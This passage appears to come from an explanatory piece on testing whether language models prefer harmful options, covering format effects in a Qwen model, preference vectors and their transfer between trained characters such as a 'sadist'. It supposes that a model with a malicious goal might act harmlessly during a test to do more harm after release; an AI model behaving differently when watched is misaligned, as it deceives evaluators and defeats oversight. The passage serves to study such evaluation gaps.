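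Other results could mislead them too. When Jaipersaud and Creager tested an earlier Qwen model, how often it chose harm depended heavily on whether it described its action in a sentence or called a software tool, so a button might change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to malice. A model with a malicious goal might also refuse to pay during a test because it expected to do more harm after its release. Gilg and colleagues' method might help by showing whether the model still represented the harmful option as better when it chose the harmless one. But a preference vector taken from one character may not work on another character produced by training. The vector carried over between the trained characters in Llama 3.1 8B, but not between the assistant and the sadist in Qwen 3.5.
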